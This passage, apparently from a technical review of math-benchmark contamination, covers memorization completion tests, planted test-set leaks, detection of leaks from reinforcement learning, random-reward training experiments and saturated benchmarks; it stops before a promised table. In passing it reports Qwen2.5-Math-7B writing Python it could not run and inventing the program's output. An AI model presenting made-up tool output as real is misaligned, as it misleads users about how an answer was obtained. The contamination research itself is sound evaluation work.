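Test problems can also enter the training data through text that another model wrote. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes 11 million synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, all generated by GPT models. Since GPT-3.5 might have trained on the GSM8K test set and reproduced parts of it, the researchers searched for runs of 13 words that the synthetic problems shared with the test set, ignoring numbers and punctuation. They found matches in only 22 problems, but they note that nobody has a reliable way to check for anything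 beyond exact matches.

Even MATH's own training and test sets overlap. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024) found that 228 of the 5,000 test questions, about 5%, share a run of 20 words or symbols with the training set. A model trained only on the training set has therefore still seen some of the test wording.

### Completing a problem from its beginning

Wu and colleagues tested for memorization by giving a model the first part of a problem and checking whether it wrote the rest word for word. One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power. They cut off the text before 2<sup>24</sup>. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors, and added five multiple-choice options.

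The table shows how often each base model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

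Alibaba released both Qwen models before the 2025 AIME took place and before this edition of LiveMathBench came out, and neither model could reproduce any problem from either benchmark. The 273 exact completions on MATH-500 are very hard to explain except by earlier training on the text. Publication alone does not make a model memorize a problem, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one problem from MinervaMath, which dates from 2022 and was public long before Qwen2.5.

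The last few words of a problem are often predictable, so a model given most of the text can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen. Given the first 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, which it cannot have trained on. Results with the first 60% are therefore better evidence of whether a model has seen a problem before.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could answer correctly without the full question. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly, about three-quarters of its score with the full text. The Llama 3.1 8B base model answered 2.4% correctly, but it answered only 1.6% correctly even with the complete question, so Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. The Instruct model scored 43.6% with the full text and 15.0% with 60% of it, keeping about a third of its score.

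Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite AIME problems that it could not solve. Given 80% of the text, it reproduced the endings of 17 of the 30 problems from 2024, but it solved only 4 of the 30 when it had the full text. A low solve rate is therefore not a safe sign that a problem is new to a model, although Lightman and colleagues had suggested treating it as one.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers on the 2024 exam depended very little on seeing the whole question. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, it scored 18.3% with the full text and 14.2% with only the first 40%. On the 2025 exam, it scored 6.9% with the full text and 0% with the first 40%. Most of its success on the 2024 exam therefore looks like recall.

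A failed completion test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The newer Qwen3 models show this clearly, again with the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem:

| Size | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| 8B | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| 14B | 43.6% | 7.4% |

Each post-trained model and its base model were trained on the same pretraining text. Post-training made the models much less likely to continue a question word for word, perhaps because they had learned to respond to questions instead. A low completion rate in an instruct model therefore does not rule out exposure. The rate also rises with model size, so it partly measures how much a model can retain.

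All of these are test problems. Wu and colleagues did not include GSM8K or any training split. Their result is a good reason to distrust Qwen scores on MATH-500, but it doesn't show whether the models had already seen the training problems, on which the reward saturates.

### New problems of the same kind

Testing a model on new problems shows whether exposure has affected its score, without requiring it to recite anything. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI published results on GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new word problems that people had written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that their GSM8K scores were inflated. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The study first appeared before Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were released, so its original results do not cover the models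 in the saturated runs.

The old and new problems must be equally difficult, and new editions of an exam do not guarantee this. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from a highly selective Indian engineering entrance exam. With its best prompting method, GPT-4 scored 0.338 on questions from the 2023 exam, which were too recent to be in its training data, and 0.396 on older questions. The researchers concluded that contamination was low, which agreed with web searches and a completion test that suggested about 6% contamination. But some of the older exams were easier, so the 0.058 gap could come from difficulty, exposure or both.

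Comparing a model's solve rates on the training and test splits is easier, but it can miss prior exposure because a model trained on both splits may do equally well on them.

### A leak planted on purpose

The training data of public models is unknown, so researchers cannot compare them with otherwise identical models that were not trained on the test problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim (*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, 2026) created such pairs from two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3 base models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each model in two separate runs, each on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and math. In one of the two runs, they inserted five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, a programming benchmark, into the first 2 billion tokens.

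The contaminated models' scores jumped when they were trained on the leaked problems. The advantage then shrank as training continued on clean text and was close to zero by the end of the 25 billion tokens. A comparison at that point would have suggested that the leak had no effect.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both models in each pair further on the benchmarks' training splits, which did not contain the leaked problems. For GSM8K, one version used supervised fine-tuning and the other used a single pass of GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. The contaminated models regained their advantage, which was more than 2 percentage points in every case but one and reached 4 points for the smallest Qwen model. So reinforcement learning on clean problems can raise a test score partly by restoring the advantage gained from leaked test problems.

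These differences are small. With 1,319 test problems and accuracies between 30% and 70%, the researchers' formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 to 4 points for the gap between two models, not counting variation between training runs. Most of the individual gaps are therefore uncertain, and the argument depends on the gaps having the same direction across models and tasks.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked test. After GRPO, they were also somewhat ahead on GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K problems that the researchers had not leaked. In larger models, the advantage was less specific to the leaked problems after GRPO but more specific to them after fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that GRPO can turn leaked material into a more general ability.

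They suspect two causes. The leaked problems were high-quality training data, and they were formatted exactly like the final evaluation prompts. The second cause could also help explain the difference between the two methods. The fine-tuning examples used the same format, so both models in a pair learned it, and any head start disappeared. GRPO used a different format, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, so the contaminated model could keep its head start on any test with the evaluation prompt. But this can't be the full explanation, because such a head start should also have appeared on GSMPlus before GRPO, and it didn't.

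The leak can also affect scores on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems. A model that partly remembers the original problem may do better on the edited version without having become better at word problems in general.

The experiment probably understates the effect of exposure. Both models in each pair trained on about 6.5 billion tokens of OpenMath-Instruct, a collection of worked problems modeled largely on GSM8K and MATH, so even the "clean" models had trained on many closely related problems. GSM8K may also have been in the original Qwen2.5 models' training data. The experiment measures the extra effect of adding five copies of the test problems, and that effect, a few points, is too small to explain how a model starts out solving 80% of GSM8K.

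### Pretraining data and the size of the gain

Exposure to related problems does not always reduce the gains from reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them math. They saved copies of the model during pretraining and applied reinforcement learning to each.

After only 4 billion tokens, training on problems modeled on GSM8K raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%. Learning the answer format can't explain much of that gain, because the untrained model had eight worked examples in its prompt. But results this early were unreliable, and some runs that differed only in random seed failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

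Reinforcement learning was less effective on MATH, so the team tried two changes to pretraining. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its score before reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding about 10 billion tokens of math and reasoning text to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining data made the gain substantially larger. More than 1 billion of those tokens were worked solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so the model had trained on similar problems and possibly on close variants.

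This comparison changed both the amount and the kind of training text. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since the larger model used far more computation without a larger gain. But the experiment does not show whether the gain came from broad mathematical practice or specifically from the MATH-style solutions.

The result is compatible with the idea that exposure makes gains vanish, because GRPO's signal is weak at both very low and very high solve rates. The same pretraining data could increase the gain for a weak model by giving it more correct rollouts, and reduce the gain for a strong model by removing its last failures.

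When Bansal and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on full worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning to the same questions, its single-attempt accuracy rose but its pass@32 fell slightly. Both rose when they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Their explanation is that a fine-tuned model mostly refines solutions it already knows, while a model without them has to find its own. This could also explain why the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained from AdaBack on GSM8K only when it had not been fine-tuned on the solutions first.

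### Leaks during reinforcement learning

Developers often apply reinforcement learning before they release a model, and they may use the public training splits of GSM8K or MATH, as DeepSeek did. A researcher who then trains the released model on those splits could unknowingly repeat part of its earlier training.

Such exposure is hard to detect afterwards. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning make the exact text of the training data more probable, so a detector can look for text that the model finds unusually easy to predict. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own solutions instead, so it leaves much less of this evidence.

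In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder this makes detection. They added half of a test's problems to a reinforcement learning run, then tried to identify them. They scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random leaked problem above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Three detectors based on the predictability of text had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.53.

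The team's own method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem and then to give a different solution. If the model's uncertainty rises and falls in nearly the same pattern both times, the method flags the problem as leaked, because the model may be stuck on a path that training rewarded. The method averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, which is better than chance but too low to judge individual problems. Two of the four tests were AIME exams with only 30 problems each, so their results have a standard error of about 0.09.

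Exposure during pretraining makes it even harder to detect which problems a model saw during reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues put half of the GSM8K test set into a reinforcement learning run for a small Qwen model. Self-Critique detected these problems much better when they showed the weakest signs of exposure during pretraining. GSM8K is so widely copied that traces from pretraining can hide those from reinforcement learning.

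Using a model's internal activity to detect prior exposure has had mixed results. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, blanked out key information in a problem and measured how much the model's internal activity changed, compared with the change for similar problems. Along with two related measures, this gave an AUC of 0.80 for one model, 0.63 for a second and 0.54 for a third. The leaked problems came from the models' training data and the clean ones from the 2026 AIME, so differences in style may have helped the method tell them apart. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies do not provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

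### The models in the saturated runs

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score, meant to detect memorized text, for several small models, including ones whose rewards saturated early or whose scores leveled off. On MATH, the score was 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training text predates the dataset. On GSM8K, the newer models scored far higher than Pythia's 1.3%. Every model scored 0.0% on a slightly reworded version of GSM8K.

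Pythia is much weaker than the others, so part of the gap could arise because the newer models predict text better in general. The drop to zero after rewording makes memorization of the original text the more likely explanation. The paper also suggests that the models solve many of the test problems from memory, which would explain why its own methods brought only modest gains on these datasets. This argument is close to Amani and colleagues' and has the same weakness, because a model can remember the wording of a problem and still solve it by reasoning.

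These scores and the completion rates are for test problems, but exposure to the training problems is probably at least as common. Developers filter their data to remove test problems, but they have no similar reason to remove training problems, and some add them on purpose. Public copies of a dataset usually contain both the training and test problems. So it is quite likely that Llama 3B-Instruct had seen many MATH training problems before Amani and colleagues trained it, and that the Qwen models had seen many from GSM8K. The evidence does not show how much that exposure raised their solve rates.

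A completion test, which gives the model the start of each training problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest, would help show whether the model has seen the problems before. The test should preferably use the base model, because post-training makes models less likely to recite memorized text. Even if the model completed many of the problems, prior exposure would help explain the fast saturation only if, before the first update, the model solved a smaller share of new problems of equal difficulty.

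## Why random rewards raise some test scores

Researchers can use completion tests to look for signs of exposure before training starts. They can also train the model with a spurious reward, such as a coin toss, that is unrelated or opposed to correctness. A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so if the test score rises, the improvement must come from something the model already had. Researchers disagree about whether that something is a memory of leaked test problems.

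### One model, five rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five rewards and kept everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
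| Incorrect | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Most of these rewards still carry some information. For example, a wrong majority answer is often close to the right one, and a rollout has to give a readable answer to match it. Only the random reward does not depend on the rollout, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true rewards.

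Random rewards also keep the training signal from vanishing on easy problems. If a coin toss sets the reward for each of eight rollouts, fewer than 1% of groups get eight identical rewards, however easy the problem is, so the model keeps changing. But the rewards don't steer those changes toward correct answers.

Random rewards raised the model's score to 70.8%, about what it scored without the chat template before training, so they may have done little more than reverse the drop caused by the template.

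The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. Llama models and OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not improve or got worse under most spurious rewards, and OLMo-2 improved substantially only with true rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly gained from every reward except the random one.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference between model families to behavior learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the output, 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. It was right in 60.9% of its answers with code and 28.0% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with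 code rose to 95.6%.

To test whether code causes the higher accuracy, the team made models start every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, without training them further. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Getting a model to use code can therefore produce most of a 21-point gain by itself, but only if the model uses code well.

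Code does not fully explain the gains. The incorrect reward raised MATH-500 scores just as much when it was given only to answers without code, but the format reward no longer raised them under the same restriction.

This account is also compatible with some prior exposure to the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the team changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model repeating memorized answers could not do. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories. Familiar wording seems to trigger code writing, so the model probably trained on many similar problems with solutions in code.

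### Two token probabilities

The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, and random rewards assign them regardless of the answers, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, GRPO's limit on large changes in a token's probability, prevents this.

Clipping compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the rollout. With the usual setting of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally between these limits. Clipping removes upward pushes above the upper limit and downward pushes below the lower one, so the average push outside the limits is back toward the old probability.

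Wu and colleagues work through two cases:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first token's upper limit is above 1, so its probability can never reach it. Clipping can therefore only raise that probability. The second token can cross either limit, and clipping pushes it back whichever one it crosses. Clipping has this one-sided effect on any token with an old probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

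According to Wu and colleagues, random rewards help a model recall leaked answers because clipping gradually makes highly probable tokens even more probable. A memorized MATH-500 answer consists of such tokens. In new ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token has a probability of only about 0.5, so clipping doesn't strengthen it.

There are two gaps in this argument. First, the upward push on the 0.85 token starts only after its probability has dropped below 0.68, which is a large drop for the few updates made on one batch of rollouts. Second, clipping depends on how probable a token is, whatever the reason for that probability. A routine step in a sound solution or the first line of a Python program can also have a probability of 0.85, so the same mechanism would strengthen a good method or a bad habit as well as a memorized answer.

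Experiments on clipping have had mixed results. When Shao and colleagues turned it off in three ways, random rewards brought no robust improvement in 650 steps, and the model did not write more code. But some unclipped runs with other random seeds did improve, apparently by chance. The researchers proposed clipping as a hypothesis in the 2025 version of their paper, but presented it as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

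*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the model's starting accuracy rather than to clipping. It finds that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's token choices are. A model that is usually right produces few wrong rollouts, so random rewards reinforce few wrong answers.

### New arithmetic problems

Qwen might gain from random rewards because it remembers MATH-500 or because it is good at mathematics. Wu and colleagues reasoned that in the second case, random rewards should also work on problems that the model cannot have seen. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

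45<sup>2</sup> − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35<sup>3</sup>) + 81<sup>2</sup>

The answer is about 8586.000365. A model will rarely match so many decimals exactly, so the team gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. An answer of 8586 earns 0.9998 and an answer of 8500 earns 0.495.

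The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and validated it on 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, its score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer. When the team rewarded only wrong answers, its score collapsed.

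Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the MATH-500 gains. Their experiment does show that random rewards can't generally replace correct ones, even in Qwen. But besides being new, the RandomCalculation problems require long decimal arithmetic, and the model is much less confident about each token than on MATH-500. By the team's own clipping argument, random rewards should fail on such problems whether or not the model saw them in training. A fairer comparison would use new problems on which the model is about as confident as on MATH-500.

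The AIME allows a closer comparison, because the 2024 and 2025 exams have the same format and the completion test found signs of memorization only for 2024. Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, the four rewards other than the true one changed the model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This is weak evidence that the 2024 gain came from recall, because 10 points is only about three problems and the 2025 exam may have been harder for the model.

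### Looking for stored answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took activity from a version trained with spurious rewards and copied it into the model without that training, one layer (processing step) at a time, then measured how much of the trained version's accuracy this recovered. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the result.

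They then restored parts of some layers in the trained model to their values before training. The table shows the resulting accuracy on questions they classified as leaked.

| Layers restored | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| All (the untrained model) | 78% | 50% |

Accuracy on LiveMathBench, which is too recent for the model to have seen, stayed at 70% no matter which layers the team restored. The affected layers therefore seem to matter more for some benchmarks than others, as expected if they retrieve stored answers.

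The main weakness is the definition of a leaked question. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question the model had learned to solve would also meet that definition. The definition also conflicts with their own results, since the untrained model got 78% of the "leaked" MATH-500 questions right in this experiment. Either the test conditions differed or the classification was unstable.

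MinervaMath fits the memorization explanation even less well. The completion test found almost no sign that the model had memorized it, yet restoring layers 18 to 20 had a larger effect there than on MATH-500. Those layers may be important for whatever the model gained in training, including answers it did not memorize.

The team also built a detector that weakens selected neurons in layer 19 when a question looks leaked. It responded to 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly got right, and 19 of those 128 answers became wrong again. It responded to none of the 130 questions from the 2025 AIME and LiveMathBench. This is reasonable evidence that some of the gains depend on a mechanism specific to MATH-500. The other 109 answers stayed correct, either because the memory is spread over more of the network or because the model did not need it.

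Another measurement suggests that the model was recalling answers. As it trained with incorrect rewards, it got better at predicting MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the questions and answers together. A Llama model got worse at both.

### Large gains on problems that cannot have leaked

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried random rewards on new problems much easier than RandomCalculation's. They generated 1,000 word problems in the style of GSM8K and kept 200 for testing. In one problem, Victor buys 3 pages at $8 each and pays with $84, and the answer is his change, $60.

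The Allen Institute publishes OLMo-2 checkpoints from many points in training, so the team could see when random rewards start to raise test scores. Each run had 500 updates, with one problem and four rollouts per update. The table shows the range of final test scores for four of the checkpoints.

| Copy of OLMo-2 7B | Before | Correct rewards, 4 runs | Random rewards, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0–2.0% | 0–2.0% |
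| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% | 2.0–13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 98.5–100% | 2.5–77.5% |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | 99.0–100% | 0–23.5% |

Mid-training is the later stage in which developers add more mathematics and other selected text. The eight random-reward runs that started from the same model, taken after its first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, ended at 2.5%, 5.0%, 16.0%, 17.5%, 59.0%, 67.5%, 77.0% and 77.5%. They used the same problems and differed only in chance events such as the coin tosses and the sampling of rollouts.

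Large gains were uncommon. Across all 12 mid-training copies, 15 of 96 random-reward runs finished at 50% or higher, and another 20 reached 50% at some point but fell back. None of the 200 runs from pretraining copies finished that high. When the team added more runs for the last copy in the table, 3 of 32 gained more than 10 points, while 15 ended at 5% or below. The average fell from about 20% to 14%.

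This spread suggests how training can help without any information about correctness. The updates cancel out on average over all possible runs, but a single run has only one sequence of coin tosses, so its updates can add up to a real change. Mao and colleagues show mathematically that the size and direction of these random changes depend on the model and its training problems. If a model already has a good method that it seldom uses, some runs will make that method more common, while others will damage it.

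Random rewards can raise scores without clipping. In an earlier set of runs in which no token crossed the clipping limits, 5 of 15 random-reward runs with four rollouts per problem gained more than 10 points. None of the 15 runs with eight rollouts gained that much, though a larger exploratory study found no such difference between group sizes.

The new problems rule out contamination as the cause, because the model cannot have memorized their answers, but earlier training on similar problems could still have played a part. OLMo-2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training split and other problems of the same kind, and random rewards began to work just after the model started training on them. The model may have learned from these problems the method that the successful runs made more common, but mid-training also changed the rest of the data and the learning rate.

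### What the successful runs learned

The scoring makes these gains harder to interpret. The prompt asked for the final answer on a separate marked line, but the main score also accepted an unmarked answer or, failing that, the last number in the output. If only properly marked answers count, all 15 high-scoring runs fall below 50%, and 11 fall to zero. These models got more numbers right without learning the requested format, which they mostly did not follow.

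Some untrained copies also answered the question, then made up and answered another, so the program could pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the first answer, the starting score of the copy from the end of pretraining rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. Much of that copy's gain from correct rewards could therefore come from learning to stop after one answer. The score of the copy from 5 billion tokens into mid-training rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%, so this problem explains little of its low starting score.

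Scores could rise even without the training questions. The team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. For the last OLMo-2 copy, 4 of 32 runs still gained more than 10 points, and the best reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run gained more than 10 points.

Leaked answers alone can't easily explain the results of the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The model started at about 44% on the new word problems. After training on prompts made of the math instruction and random tokens, which contained no real problem whose answer it could recall, four of eight runs gained more than 10 points, and two passed 90%. But scores fell in other runs, so the average over all eight was only 51%.

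### The same rollouts for two models

*Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes stronger models' larger gains to the rollouts they generate, which depend on a model's starting accuracy. Mao and colleagues gave two models the same rollouts to test whether rollouts alone explain the difference.

One experiment used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, and both checkpoints then trained on both sets with identical coin-toss rewards. The experiment used no clipping and was repeated 16 times.

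| Rollouts from | Copy in training | Before | Best final score | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

In one run, the mid-training copy reached 80.0% when trained on rollouts from the weaker copy. The weaker copy never finished above 9.5% when trained on the same rollouts, though it reached 33.0% at one point during training. Both copies received the same wrong answers with the same rewards, so the difference must come from the model being trained.

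The averages are much less dramatic than the best scores. Only one of the team's six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that, on the weaker copy's rollouts, the mid-training copy's score changed more, counting both gains and losses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mid-training copy is easier to change, but weaker evidence that it reliably improves more.

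Reporting the best score also lets information about the correct answers affect the result. Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no such information, but picking the best of eight runs by test score uses it. The average over all runs is a better measure of what random rewards usually do.

### A control without a gain

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's next model family, includes a negative control, a run in which the researchers expect no effect. After decontamination, training with random rewards did not raise scores. This would show that the tests were clean if random rewards raised scores on all contaminated tests and no others.

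Mao and colleagues found evidence against both assumptions. They used random rewards to train a checkpoint from late in OLMo-3 7B's mid-training on their new word problems. Four of eight runs gained more than 10 points, and the best rose from 30% to 90%. Random rewards can therefore help this model family on clean tests, so the flat result in the control cannot be due to clean data alone. The results may differ because the two experiments used different tests and training procedures.

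A leak also might not produce a gain in every run. Suppose random rewards raise the score on a leaked test in half of all runs. One flat run would then be unsurprising, but four in a row would have a probability of only 6%. If random rewards raised the score in only 3 of 32 runs, as they did for the last OLMo-2 copy, four flat runs in a row would have a probability of 67%. The control is therefore some evidence against a leak, but how strong it is depends on the number of runs and on how often a real leak would produce a gain. A more direct check is to search the training data for the test problems, which is possible because the Allen Institute publishes that data.

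The random-reward control is more useful for testing whether a gain depends on information about correctness or on changes that any training would cause. If correct rewards raise a score and random rewards do not, the gain probably depends on that information. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend random and format rewards as baselines, along with tests on several model families. The spread between OLMo-2 runs shows that these baselines need many seeds.

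### What a gain from random rewards proves

Contamination can probably produce such gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized much of MATH-500, and the results from the two AIME exams and the layer experiments fit the idea that training made some stored answers easier to retrieve. But a gain from random rewards does not prove contamination, because Qwen2.5-7B and two generations of OLMo made similar gains on problems that did not exist when the models were trained.

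The gains also provide no direct evidence about the training problems, which matter for reward saturation. Under coin-toss rewards, the average training reward stays near 0.5 whatever the model answers, so it can't show whether the problems were easy or familiar, and all of the evidence comes from test scores.

Kocyigit and Yildirim built pairs of models, one with a planted GSM8K leak and one without, that would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train both models in each pair with random rewards over many seeds, then compare their average gains on the leaked problems and on new ones of equal difficulty. If contamination causes the effect, the model with the leak should gain more, mainly on the leaked problems.

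## What a nearly full test score can and cannot show

A test can saturate just as a training set can. If a model already answers 95% of the problems correctly, a better training method can raise the score by at most five points. Wrong reference answers reduce the possible gain further, and what remains may be smaller than the test's sampling error.

### Where the tests stand

The newest scores come from websites that collect published results. One of them, LLM Reference, lists a GSM8K score of 96.1% from November 2026 for a heavily compressed open model with 27 billion parameters, taken from the developer's own model card. By early 2025, the strongest models had already reached about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*).

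MATH-500 scores were nearly as high by then, even for small models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, April 2025) measured 94.1% for R1-Distill-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1.

Models reached nearly full scores on the AIME later. The top score in this table comes from LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, and the others come from two Wizwand leaderboards, *Mathematics on AIME 26* and *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26*.

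| Model | Score on the 2026 AIME | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 35 models | 99.2% | June 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | 90.1% | May 2026 |
| ZAYA1, 8B | 89.1% | May 2026 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 84.5% | May 2026 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think, 32B | 78.9% | May 2026 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 50.3% | May 2026 |

The model-testing company Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *AIME* leaderboard because scores have saturated. At its last update, in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.1%.

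The exam can still separate weaker models, since the lowest of the 35 scored 29.3%. Many reinforcement learning experiments start from older models that have plenty of room to improve. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a score of only 8.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2025 AIME.

### Wrong reference answers

Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 random GSM8K test problems to a range of leading models and checked by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 badly written problems and corrected one reference answer, so 9% of the sample was flawed. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 5%. They call a test cleaned this way a platinum benchmark.

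In one of the removed problems, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 176 if there are twenty stalls and 192 if there are ten, and careful reasoning cannot determine which one is the reference answer.

Cleaning the sample cut the average number of mistakes per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent mistakes came from flaws in the test. But the models still matched the reference on most of the flawed problems, so the ceiling is well above 91%. At the average rate, a model that made no real mistakes would lose about 5 of the 300 problems and score roughly 98.4%. To score higher, it would have to guess what the problem's writer meant or remember the reference answer, so the last point or two on GSM8K doesn't measure arithmetic.

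The count of flawed problems is a minimum, because the method misses any problem on which every model agrees with a wrong reference.

When a test leaves little room for improvement, training methods of different strength also get similar scores. Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K and can still gain about 3.4 points. A method that corrects half of its remaining real mistakes would raise the score to 96.7%, and one that corrects a quarter would raise it to 95.9%, a difference of about 11 problems out of 1,319. If the model started at 50% on a test with correct reference answers, the same two methods would raise its score to 75% and 62.5%.

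Similar scores near the ceiling can also mean that two models are about equally capable. Light-R1, a further-trained version of R1-Distill-7B, scored 93.5% on MATH-500, while R1-Distill-7B scored 94.1%. That result alone could be a ceiling effect. But the two models also had similar scores on a set of olympiad problems, 68.0% and 67.3%, where both had plenty of room to improve. This shows that the extra training did little for performance on either test.

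### The smallest difference each test can detect

Even with perfect references, a test is only a sample of the problems it could have contained. If a model answers n problems once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For GSM8K at 95%, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,319), or 0.6 points.

Telling two methods apart takes a larger difference than this, because both scores have error. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference between the methods must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference. The table gives this required difference in points.

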